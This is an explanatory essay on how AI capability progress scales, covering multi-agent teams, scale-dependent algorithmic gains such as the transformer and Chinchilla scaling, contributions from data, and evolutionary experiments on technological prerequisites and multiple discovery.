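Stanford researchers reached a similar result on two tests of multi-step reasoning. According to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*, a single agent almost always did at least as well as a team of agents with the same total compute. Every handover between agents risked losing information. Teams did better mainly when the researchers had corrupted the text or when the underlying model was weak.

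Larger groups of agents can also fail to agree. Researchers at NTT and Harvard showed each agent part of a national flag and asked the group to agree on the country. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* reports that 16 agents did best. Smaller groups saw too little of the flag, and larger ones split into camps that confirmed their own guesses. The game ended only when at least 85% of the agents agreed for three rounds or time ran out, so it penalised disagreement more than most research does; in mathematics, for example, one agent with a valid proof is enough.

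### The case for larger teams

Much of this evidence comes from models not trained to cooperate. Noam Brown of OpenAI says that earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. The company now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages. Results from the older models may therefore understate what models trained to work together can do.

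Understanding AI also describes a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and Berkeley that conflicts with the simplest version of Naam's claim. On some tests, teams of agents scored higher than single agents that had plenty of time and resources, and on one task, only the team reached the end. Teams helped most on long tasks where they could check their progress. The paper covers only a few cases, so it shows that a team can sometimes do more than save time, but not how often.

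Ord's figures fall between the two positions. He uses a measure from economics, λ, under which *n* agents work *n*^λ times as fast as one. If λ were 1, speed would rise in proportion to the number of agents. He estimates 0.5 to 0.7 for teams of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as for human teams. By that estimate, 100 agents would work 10 to 25 times as fast as one and use 4 to 10 times as much total agent time. These power-law returns are much better than logarithmic ones, but they apply only to speed.

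Even if a team of agents only saves time, that can matter a great deal. If Ord's range applied to the Navier–Stokes run, a single agent would have needed one to six years to do the same work. Few laboratories would have let it run that long, particularly with a better model due within months. But Brown said OpenAI had no evidence that it needed 10,000 agents, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. He attributed the result mainly to a very powerful model, and less than 10% of it to the use of many agents.

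### How steep returns produce a steady total

Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score, because any one test soon becomes too easy to tell new models apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which fits this formula to published results:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the difficulty of the test. The constant α sets how sharply scores on that test rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Two models that took different tests can be compared through other models that took both.

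The team fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, without using dates or compute. The best models' capability still rose in nearly a straight line over time, by about 0.55 units a year, which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The published index uses a different scale, and in its September 2026 update Epoch reported a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. The index rose about 16 points a year between GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch had earlier found that the best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before.

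Diminishing returns can still produce a straight line as long as the inputs keep multiplying, and the inputs can take turns. Under Ord's exchange rates, the combined effect equals the multiple of pre-training, times the multiple of reasoning to the power 2/3, times the multiple of reinforcement learning to the power 1/3. Two invented years show how different mixtures can produce much the same result:

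| Increase over the year | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training compute | none | 8 times |
| Reasoning per answer | 10 times | 3 times |
| Reinforcement learning | 100 times | 2 times |
| Equivalent increase in pre-training alone | about 22 times | about 21 times |

The sum leaves out better algorithms and counts some gains twice, since reinforcement learning helps partly by making longer reasoning useful. Still, it shows why a steady index is poor evidence that any one input is still as useful as before. In the sum, pre-training contributes nothing in the first year, and reinforcement learning contributes very little in the second.

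The index also leaves out cost. Many of its entries are models at their most expensive settings, such as GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, so a laboratory can raise its score by spending more on each answer. Ord made the same point in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* about METR's measurements of task length, which he thought might keep rising partly because of greater spending. The index's tests also lean towards questions with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning works best.

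Whether progress looks steady also depends on the scale. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's results and found that a rise of 0.55 units corresponds to tasks about 7.6 times longer. Constant yearly gains in their scores therefore correspond to exponential growth in task length. A company that sells hours of finished work might see no diminishing returns, even though the compute needed per index point would rise every year.

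Ord's prediction for 2027, like his argument about pre-training, depends on budgets growing more slowly. It doesn't require any returns curve to change shape. Better algorithms could offset the slower growth in spending, so testing his view requires figures for spending as well as scores.

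## Improvements that pay off only at large scale

Better algorithms can make up for slower growth in spending only if their benefits don't depend on that growth. Some of the most important ones apparently did depend on it, because they gave a modest advantage in small training runs and a very large one in big runs. Laboratories would have gained much less from them if budgets had not grown.

### Two ways to improve on a flattening curve

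Suppose an established method's reducible loss follows a power law, a·C^(−b), where C is training compute. A new method might need only a third as much compute to reach any given loss. On a chart with logarithmic axes, its line would run parallel to the old one and below it. Alternatively, the new method might have a larger exponent b, in which case its line would be steeper and its advantage would grow with compute.

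The compute-equivalent gain expresses this lead as a multiple. If the old method needs compute C to reach a certain loss and the new method needs only C/f, the gain is f. Setting the two losses equal and solving for f gives:

f(C) = k·C^(1 − b/b′)

Here b is the old exponent, b′ is the new one, and k is a constant that depends on the heights of the two lines. If b and b′ are equal, the exponent on C is zero, so the gain is k at every scale. If b′ is larger than b, the gain grows with compute, and the new method is a scale-dependent improvement.

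If the old exponent is 0.06 and the new one is 0.08, the power of C is 0.25, so the gain rises tenfold with each 10,000-fold increase in compute. The table compares this steeper method, assumed to match the old one at 10¹⁶ operations, with a parallel method that always needs a third of the old compute.

| Compute used by the old method | Gain from the parallel method | Gain from the steeper method | Compute the steeper method needs |
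|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 3 | 0.1 | 10¹³ |
| 10¹⁶ | 3 | 1 | 10¹⁶ |
| 10²⁰ | 3 | 10 | 10¹⁹ |
| 10²⁴ | 3 | 100 | 10²² |

A laboratory that compared the methods at 10¹² operations would think the steeper one harmful, and at 10¹⁶ it would choose the parallel one. Both judgments would be clearly wrong at 10²⁴, where the steeper method would perform better.

Only the steeper method also slows diminishing returns. With an exponent of 0.06, halving the reducible loss takes about 100,000 times more compute. The parallel method cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss to a third but leaves that multiple unchanged. The steeper method lowers the multiple to about 5,800.

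### What small experiments fail to explain

Anson Ho and other researchers estimated in 2024, using data from hundreds of published language models, that training algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at METR, later argued that the estimated efficiency gain might be about ten times too high, because the newest algorithms tend to appear in the largest training runs, which makes the effect of better algorithms hard to separate from the effect of scale.

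In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the individual inventions behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain. They started with ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. In each ablation, they replaced one modern component with an older one and measured how much more compute the model then needed.

The gains were small. The largest, 1.87-fold, came from moving the step that rescales the network's internal values to an earlier point in each layer. A better optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) gave 1.67-fold, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44-fold. None of the other changes tested gave more than 1.2-fold.

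The gains also overlapped. Four changes that engineers had made to the transformer since 2017 should have improved efficiency 3.55-fold if their separate gains multiplied, but together they improved it only 1.33-fold. Adding the earlier switch to transformers from LSTMs, the networks that led the field before 2017, raised the predicted gain to 21.7-fold and the measured gain to 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would run worse than a Model T did, so the test would exaggerate how much engines alone have improved.

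The researchers couldn't easily test some other advances at this size, so they used published estimates of the gains: about twofold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, about threefold for better data, and 1.6-fold for better tokenizers. Multiplied by the measured 7.9, these give a total of about 76, which leaves a factor of roughly 290 unaccounted for.

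### The transformer's growing lead

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network, so it has to compress earlier tokens into a running summary of fixed size, while a transformer can access each one directly. The transformer's advantage might grow with scale partly because a more capable model can make more use of distant words. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that LSTMs did as well as transformers on tokens near the beginning of a passage but fell behind on later ones.

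Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate separately for each kind and assumed an irreducible loss of 1.9. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above that floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it. Extrapolating the fitted lines to the compute budgets of 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, gives a gain of about 77 times.

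Models at both thresholds are very weak. A total loss of 5.3 is a perplexity of about 200, and a loss of 4.4 is a perplexity of about 80. The lead had already more than tripled between these two thresholds.

The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, so halving the reducible loss takes about 31,000 times more compute with one and 1,700 times with the other. Undoing the four later changes to the transformer lowered its exponent only to 0.089. Most of the refinements after 2017 therefore moved the line without tilting it much. (The exponents are well below the 0.178 of the corrected Chinchilla fit, which comes from different text and a different tokenizer. Only comparisons within the study are safe.)

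### A rule that was harmless when tested

The other large scale-dependent gain comes from replacing the 2020 advice of Kaplan and colleagues with the 2022 Chinchilla advice, which puts more of any extra compute into training text. Gundlach and colleagues took the published Chinchilla formula as the truth and calculated how much compute a laboratory would waste by following the 2020 advice. Their equations give:

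| Training compute | Tokens per parameter under the 2020 advice | Gain from switching to the 2022 advice |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 23 | about 1.0 |
| 10²² | 1 | about 3.4 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.1 | about 18 |

At 10¹⁹ operations, the 2020 advice gives almost the same ratio of tokens to parameters as Chinchilla used, so following it does no harm. At 10²⁴, it recommends a model with 1.2 trillion parameters trained on only 140 billion tokens, while a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would give about 90 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens. The error grows because each tenfold increase in compute widens the gap between the two recommendations by the same factor.

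These figures are approximate because the calculation uses the 2022 constants that Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected, and because nobody knows how many developers followed the 2020 advice.

### Putting the total back together

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 2023 budgets of about 1.3 × 10²² operations, replacing LSTMs with transformers sized by the 2020 advice gives a 352-fold gain. Changing to the 2022 advice multiplies that by 3.7, and everything else they count multiplies it by another 2.6. The total is about 3,360, and the original 22,000 is only 6.5 times as large.

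Because the gains multiply, the researchers use logarithms to calculate each change's share of the total. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the reconstructed total, and the switch from LSTMs accounts for 72% by itself. An earlier version of the study gave 91% for the larger budgets of 2025, according to MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary from the laboratory where most of the team works.

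For someone whose computing budget stayed at 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms may have become only about 20 times more efficient over the decade. By comparison, hardware improved about 32-fold in ten years under Moore's law, the old rule that chips double in power every two years.

A yearly rate of algorithmic progress therefore means little without a baseline. Suppose a laboratory had built the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year, only larger. Its efficiency would seem to rise by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, without any new invention, but it would stay twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer.

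That constant may be wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models kept growing with compute. One study estimated a sevenfold advantage at 10²² operations, and the other a twentyfold advantage at 10²⁰. The estimates differ widely, but if the advantage does grow with compute, the 88% is too low.

### Small models and a long extrapolation

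The main weakness of the reconstruction is how far it extrapolates. At 40 tokens per parameter, the largest transformer used about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations. The 2023 estimate is for a budget more than 60,000 times larger, and extending a straight line that far magnifies any error in its slope. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the gap between the two exponents a quarter smaller or larger while keeping the losses measured at 10¹⁶ operations. The total of 3,360 fell to 485 with the smaller gap and rose to 35,860 with the larger one.

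The slope also depends on how well they tuned the LSTM. Porian and colleagues had already shown that poor tuning can distort a scaling law, and researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers but very little time on LSTMs. Dropping one recommended setting lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9, and other such improvements may remain undiscovered. The LSTM's weight updates also accounted for only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer could learn from relationships across 128. That was close to normal practice for LSTMs, but it may have limited their performance.

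The evidence that the lead grows is stronger than the evidence for its size. The rise from 7.9 to 29 occurs in or near the range of compute that the team tested, and other evidence agrees with it. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) estimated the transformer's gain from the training compute reported in the original transformer paper. On English–German translation, the smaller transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations to beat the strongest earlier combination of systems, which had used 7.7 × 10¹⁹. On English–French, the larger transformer matched a similar combination with about a fiftieth of the compute. They conclude that the gain was 20- to 50-fold. This is only a rough check, because the rivals weren't LSTMs and the task was different, but the estimate is similar to what the fitted lines give.

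### Weaker evidence from two model sizes

Sanderson and colleagues call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears at larger scales. They also trained small language models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for the same number of steps and measured each method's compute-equivalent gain.

| Method | Expected type | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
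|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |

Attention is the part of a transformer that uses information from earlier tokens. Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing some of attention's calculations, and sparse attention saves computation by skipping some tokens. Both hurt the smaller model's performance but barely affected the larger model's. Sanderson and colleagues interpret this as the expected pattern, but the results show only that the harm nearly disappeared, not that either method improved performance. Two model sizes are also too few to establish a trend.

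The published results have further problems. Both attention methods ended with a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model, so by the study's own definition their gains should have been above 1. The supposedly independent methods also lost much of their benefit as the model grew. Combined with a third method, they gave gains of 3.5 in the smaller model and 1.8 in the larger. The training runs stopped well before the models had finished learning, so some of these differences may reflect the stage of training as much as the size of the model.

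### Does most of the progress come from data?

The ablations did not cover training text, which may matter more than any change to the network since 2019. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose an openly published model recipe and an open text dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models with different combinations of the two. Because loss is not a fair way to compare models trained on different text, they used the average score on ten relatively easy tests.

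At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data gave a 12.0-fold efficiency gain, and better models gave a 3.7-fold gain over the same period. The two gains were mostly independent. If they multiply, the total is about 44-fold, which means efficiency nearly doubled each year at a fixed budget. The 2019 text contained about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. By 2025, open collections drew on the whole web, and their makers trained separate programs to predict which pages would improve a model.

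This seems to contradict the credit that Gundlach and colleagues give to the transformer because the two studies cover different periods. Patel and Han begin with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their study leaves out the switch to transformers, the largest change in the longer history. Their result is a better guide to what researchers achieved after that switch.

They also warn against concluding that research on models mattered little. As training runs grow, they become unstable and run out of memory. Much research on models removed these obstacles, which lets a laboratory use a hundred times more compute but doesn't make any single operation more productive. Compute-equivalent gain doesn't capture most of this benefit. Sanderson and colleagues measured a gain of about 1.0 for FlashAttention, a technique that moves data around a chip more efficiently, even though it cut the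 larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

Data improvements may also fade with scale. Patel and Han suggest that poor text wastes a small model's limited capacity, while a large model can still learn something useful from it. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it many times. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped less as compute grew, until training on unfiltered data worked best. If that holds widely, the 12.0 overstates how much better filtering helped the largest models. But it could understate the overall gain from better data if larger collections became more valuable at the same time.

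### If compute stopped growing

Forecasters estimating how fast AI could improve on a fixed stock of computers often start from past algorithmic progress. They usually treat capability as algorithmic efficiency, A, multiplied by training compute, T. Under that assumption, a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency is worth the same however much compute is used.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe an extreme alternative:

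capability = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) means whichever of the two is smaller. Better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough compute to use them:

| Algorithms (A) | Compute (T) | Capability, usual model | Capability, alternative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

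In the third row, researchers have made their algorithms ten times better without raising capability. When compute then rises tenfold, capability rises a hundredfold, because the better algorithms become useful too. If compute never rises, capability stays at T² no matter how much the algorithms improve. The same limit would apply to AI systems trying to improve themselves with a fixed amount of compute.

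Real algorithms are less extreme than this. The transformer beat the LSTM even in tiny runs, and Patel and Han measured large gains with compute fixed at 10¹⁹ operations. A halt in compute growth would therefore probably slow algorithmic progress but not stop it. Cunningham and colleagues say that the scaling experiments prove the usual model wrong "conclusively". That is fair for the claim that gains can vary with scale, but too strong for any particular forecast.

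These improvements are also a good reason not to use past progress to predict progress in a world short of compute. Budgets were growing quickly, so researchers had a strong incentive to find methods that worked well in large runs, and they had the machines to test them. If compute stopped growing, methods that needed still larger runs would be useless, and nobody could test them. Researchers might instead look for ways to get more from small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. We can't tell from the historical record how much they would find, because the best-funded researchers had little reason to try.

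One figure in the same paper suggests that they might find a good deal. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which they attribute to better algorithms. That is about 2.5-fold a year for a small, fixed target, far faster than the small-scale progress in the LSTM study. The comparison is loose, since training time can fall when software uses a chip more efficiently, even if the number of operations stays the same. People had also concentrated on that one target, and their techniques may not work as well on others. Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with the view that little improvement is left to find in small training runs.

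Forethought adds that scale dependence could make the next stage either faster or slower than the last. If each level of compute makes its own set of methods worthwhile, the methods available at a level nobody has reached may yield much more or much less progress than those found so far. Past rates of discovery would then predict future rates less well than forecasters usually assume.

### Knowing a good idea when it appears

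Laboratories can't afford to test every idea at full size. In a 2025 interview that Sanderson and colleagues quote, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said that researchers usually try many ideas at small scale, take the promising ones to medium scale, and put those that still work into larger experiments. This saves a lot of compute, but it leads researchers to reject any method that is slightly worse than the old one in small runs and much better in large ones. They can also end up keeping methods, such as strict data filtering, whose benefits may disappear at larger scale.

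Researchers may therefore need compute to recognise that an idea is good, even when they don't need it to have the idea. A 1.1x gain in a small test is hard to distinguish from the effect of luckier settings, and a long-established rival method is usually better tuned. At a scale where the same method gives a 10x gain, careless tuning can't obscure the gain. Forethought illustrates this by imagining a world where nobody had invented the transformer by 2026. Even a badly built one would then beat an LSTM by a factor of about 100, so researchers would be very unlikely to take much longer to discover it.

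Reinforcement learning may also pay off only at large scale. A model has to solve some problems before training can reward it for solving them, so researchers who tried the technique on a weak model could easily conclude that it didn't work. Forethought thinks it likely that the gain from reinforcement learning depends on scale, but knows of no clean measurement of this.

The transformer's gain of 7.9 appeared in runs of about 10¹⁵ operations, which was very little compute by 2017 standards, so anyone who had built one and tested it properly could have seen that it was better. The Chinchilla rule is a more convincing example of an improvement that pays off only at large scale. At 10¹⁹ operations, the old and new advice performed equally well, so comparing them at that size would have given no reason to switch.

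Small runs could have revealed the mistake in the 2020 scaling law too. Pearce and Song later recovered nearly the right exponent from five tiny models by counting the parameters differently, though they already knew what answer to look for. Researchers can also recognise a good method before large runs make its advantage obvious, by testing it at several small sizes and comparing how fast it and existing methods improve, instead of comparing their scores. Between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ operations, a transformer's lead over an LSTM should more than triple, which is a strong hint of what will happen at larger scales. This approach works only if the trend lines stay straight and the tuning is equally good at every size, and experts can easily get that wrong, as the dispute over the 2020 scaling law shows.

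## What makes one development a prerequisite for another

Researchers may need an earlier development to recognise that a later idea is good. The later development may also contain the earlier one, depend on it in practice, or need it to attract funding. Some of these prerequisites are much easier to get around than others, so a forecaster who claims that one step must come before another should specify what the earlier step is needed for.

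### Four kinds of prerequisite

Logical prerequisites, such as neural networks for the transformer, are the strictest. *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004) gives a longer chain from electronics. Engineers built the amplifier in 1912 from the triode vacuum tube and other existing parts. The amplifier made possible the oscillator, which generates a pure wave. Amplifiers and oscillators then helped engineers build the mixer, which shifts a signal's frequency. Engineers later used oscillators and mixers in radio transmitters and receivers.

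A practical prerequisite is something inventors need to make an idea work, even if the idea doesn't include it. A description of a high-pressure steam engine can leave out machine tools, but according to *What do paradigm shifts look like?*, an online forum discussion, building one would have been very difficult without better metallurgy and precision engineering. For a language model, the practical prerequisites are mostly chips, data and software.

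Scientific theory is sometimes a practical prerequisite for a technology and sometimes a result of it. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine used what people knew about vacuums and air pressure, but it preceded thermodynamics by more than a century, and Sadi Carnot developed that theory by analysing existing engines. The cowpox vaccine came about 75 years before germ theory, but progress on other vaccines and on sanitation was limited until doctors had the theory.

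People also need a way to recognise that a discovery is valuable. The forum discussion mentions scurvy, for which people found several preventatives and then forgot many of them because nobody understood why they worked.

The last kind of prerequisite is whatever persuades someone to pay. When Japan wanted a loan for its first bullet trains, the World Bank could fund infrastructure but not research, so Japanese officials argued, successfully, that the trains only combined existing inventions. (These historical examples come from a contributor who admits to being an amateur in economic history, so they illustrate the categories better than they prove anything.)

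### A dependency graph for a language model

A dependency graph records which developments need which others. Some links mean that a development needs all of the items listed, and others mean that any one of them will do. A much simplified graph for a large language model might look like this:

| Development | Needs all of these | Needs any one of these |
|---|---|---|
| Large language model | The task of predicting the next word; a way to train deep networks; plentiful digital text; fast parallel chips; a sequence network | |
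| Plentiful digital text | | Web pages; scanned books |
| Fast parallel chips | | Graphics cards; purpose-built chips |
| Sequence network | A way to train deep networks | Transformer; LSTM |

A sequence network here is any design that can use earlier words to predict the next one. The model needs five things, which could arrive in 120 orders if none depended on another. The only dependency among them is that the training method must come before the sequence network, which leaves 60 orders. Three of the five can also take either of two forms, so there are 480 ways to collect all five, including the one that actually happened.

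A step is strictly necessary only if every route includes it. Every route to the language model includes the training method, but an LSTM could in principle take the place of the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues estimated, however, that at 2023 budgets, replacing LSTMs with transformers made training about 350 times more efficient. Two items can therefore be alternatives in the graph even though a laboratory could afford only one of them.

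The number of possible orders also depends on what "needs" means. Someone could have sketched a transformer before anyone knew how to train deep networks, but couldn't have found out whether it worked. If researchers only need to be able to think of the design, the transformer doesn't depend on those training methods, and all 120 orders are possible. If they must also be able to test it, and need fast chips to see that a sequence network is good, only 40 are possible.

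### Evolving circuits from simpler circuits

Nobody can rerun the history of AI with one step missing, but researchers have done this with simulated histories. Arthur and Polak wrote a program that creates logic circuits. It started with only the NAND gate, which outputs 0 when both its inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. Enough NAND gates can make any logic circuit.

At each step, the program took up to 12 existing components, wired them together at random, and compared the result with a fixed list of needs. The list included simple functions such as AND and OR, and the addition of binary numbers of up to eight digits. The program kept a circuit if it came closer to meeting a need than any earlier circuit, or did the same job with fewer parts. That circuit then became a component for building others.

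Some runs produced an 8-bit adder, which adds two eight-digit binary numbers. More than 10¹⁷⁷,⁵⁵⁴ different functions have the same number of inputs and outputs, so random wiring alone would almost certainly never have produced the adder. The program succeeded because it could build on simpler circuits it had already kept.

Arthur and Polak then removed one of the intermediate needs, the full adder, which adds two binary digits and a third digit carried over from the previous column. With the full adder on a short list of needs chosen to help with addition, the program evolved an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps. Without it, the program didn't find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps.

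The number of possible functions helps explain why. There are 65,536 possible functions with a full adder's three inputs and two outputs, but about 280 trillion with a 2-bit adder's four inputs and three outputs. Random wiring doesn't produce every function equally often, so these numbers aren't the actual odds, but they show how much harder it is to produce the larger adder by chance.

The program didn't always need a finished full adder to build the 2-bit adder, however. Having the full adder on the list made the program keep circuits that partly worked as one. Those circuits were also useful for the 2-bit adder, so the program occasionally found the 2-bit adder first.

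The order of invention also varied. NOT is a simpler function than implication, which outputs 0 only when its first input is 1 and its second is 0, but in some runs the program found implication first and used it in many later circuits. In *An Experiment in Evolution*, Arthur compares this to a society that discovers bronze before iron and so makes many things out of bronze that it would otherwise have made out of iron. He also suggests that radar might not have developed without radio and the need for radio communication. The experiment makes this plausible but can't show that nothing else would have led to radar.

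Intermediate needs helped only if they were related to the goal. When Arthur and Polak replaced these needs with randomly generated functions of the same size, the program did worse, and it often failed to reach random goals. Addition suits this method unusually well, because repeating small adders makes larger ones.

Suyama and Sato (2020), in *Investigation into Open-Ended Fitness Landscape through Evolutionary Logical Circuits*, repeated the experiment with groups of one, two, four or eight simulated inventors who shared their circuits. A lone inventor never met all 16 needs on the list within 100,000 steps, while groups of eight did so in all 20 runs, after about 53,000 steps on average. Larger groups invented faster, but not in proportion to their size. Inventions also came in bursts, with a key circuit leading quickly to several others before progress slowed again. Suyama and Sato noticed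 this pattern of repeated S-curves only after the fact, so they treat it as tentative.

### Evolving a complex function with some rewards removed

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues ran a similar test with more repetitions and a clearer comparison in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003). They used digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. The original organism could copy itself but couldn't perform any logic functions. Organisms that evolved any of nine such functions received extra processing time, with more given for harder functions.

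The hardest function, EQU, compares two strings of binary digits and outputs 1 wherever they match. It takes at least five NAND operations, more than any of the other eight. The team changed which functions earned a reward and counted how many populations evolved EQU:

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
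| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The middle row covers every way of removing one or two of the eight simpler functions, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved at least once in every case. The drop from 46% to 34% could be due to chance, or fewer rewards may have made EQU somewhat less likely. With no rewards for simpler functions, EQU never evolved, even though those populations produced more different programs on average. Fifty failures would be unlikely if the true success rate were above about 6%, but they don't prove that EQU can't evolve without those rewards.

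In the 23 successful populations from the first row, the parent of the first organism to perform EQU could already perform at least four of the simpler functions, and usually about seven. But each simpler function was missing from at least one of these parents. EQU therefore needed some simpler functions to evolve first, but no particular one. The team didn't try removing between three and seven of the rewards, so they can't say how many rewards EQU could evolve without.

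Whether a particular step is essential can depend on how many alternatives there are. This probably explains why losing one intermediate need stopped Arthur and Polak's program, while Lenski and colleagues' digital organisms could do without any two simpler functions. Without the full adder, Arthur and Polak's short list had no three-input need to bridge the gap between two-input functions and the four-input 2-bit adder. The digital organisms still had at least six simpler functions to build on, and many of the instructions used for those functions were also useful for EQU.

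In both experiments, the researchers stopped rewarding the simpler functions but did not make them impossible. A full adder could still appear, but the program would keep it only if it met some other need. The results are therefore better evidence about the effects of recognizing and rewarding simpler functions than about logical prerequisites. They suggest that a chain of discoveries can fail because nobody values the intermediate ones, even when every part is available.

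In five of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the mutation just before EQU appeared was harmful. When the team reversed each of these mutations, EQU disappeared in three cases, so the harmful change had been necessary in those organisms. Similarly, a researcher who rejected every idea that made results temporarily worse would miss any advance that depended on one.

### Useful steps that don't resemble the goal

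A planner could avoid these failures by rewarding the right intermediate steps. Stanley and Lehman, in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, argue that this is very hard for ambitious goals because the steps rarely resemble the final product. Engineers built early computers from vacuum tubes, which were first developed for other uses, and AlexNet ran on graphics cards made for video games.

Much of the evidence for this argument comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user chose appealing pictures from a small set, and the software generated a new set of random variations on them. Other users could then continue from any published picture. Users bred recognisable skulls, butterflies and cars this way, usually without setting out to make them. The ancestors of one skull looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

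Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether the same software could find six of these pictures again when given each one as a target. A program replaced the human users and favoured the pictures that looked most like the target. Each run had up to 30,000 generations, with ten times as many pictures per generation as the website.

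| Target picture | Generations users originally took | Successful runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

Woolley and Stanley argue that a better measure of similarity would make the program perform worse, because the program would be even less likely to keep early ancestors that look nothing like the target.

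The larger remaining objection is that a search without a target would probably fail this test too. Picbreeder's users produced that particular skull only once, and Woolley and Stanley admit that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed again from scratch. The experiment shows that similarity to a goal can be a bad guide to the next step, but it doesn't show that people without goals are more likely to reach a given goal. Research goals are also usually looser than reproducing a single picture. For example, a laboratory that wants a good translation system doesn't need it to resemble someone else's.

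Arthur and Polak's results favour narrow goals in some circumstances. Their short list of needs led to an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps, whereas some runs with the broad list took more than 675,000 steps to find a 4-bit adder. But they chose the short list already knowing that its needs were useful for addition. Goals can misdirect a search when nobody knows the intermediate steps in advance. A forecaster who works backwards from human-level AI, listing the milestones that most resemble it, could therefore miss some important ones.

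### What independent discovery shows

The history of science provides evidence from human researchers. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, Carl Wilhelm Scheele and Joseph Priestley both discovered oxygen, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray described the telephone to the patent office within hours of each other. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently.

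Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, writes that multiple independent discoveries of the same thing suggest that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. If a discovery had been possible for centuries, it would be a strange coincidence for two people to make it in the same year.

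The coincidence is less impressive than it looks, because once a discovery is widely known, nobody else can make it independently, so most recorded cases have to fall close together in time. Discoveries that stayed hidden are better evidence. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, which summarises an earlier paper by Merton, gives the example of Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death and were made again by other scientists.

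Gregor Mendel's work on heredity is a similar case. He presented it in 1865, but it attracted little attention until three botanists reached similar results in 1900. The prerequisites for making the discovery were clearly in place by 1865, but biologists apparently still lacked something they needed to recognise its importance.

According to *Final Multiple Discovery* (2026), critics object that this account overlooks creativity and the education and passion that prepare a person to use a lucky chance. They also point out that some discoveries fit the pattern better than others, and that the account doesn't explain singletons, discoveries that only one person ever made. Merton answered that all discoveries are in principle multiple, and that singletons are the exceptions that need explaining. His claim is hard to test because publishing a discovery removes the chance to see whether someone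 else would have made it.

It can also be unclear whether two people made the same discovery. Ogburn and Thomas's list includes the nebular hypothesis about the origin of the solar system, which Immanuel Kant proposed in 1755 and Pierre-Simon Laplace set out in much more scientific detail in 1796.

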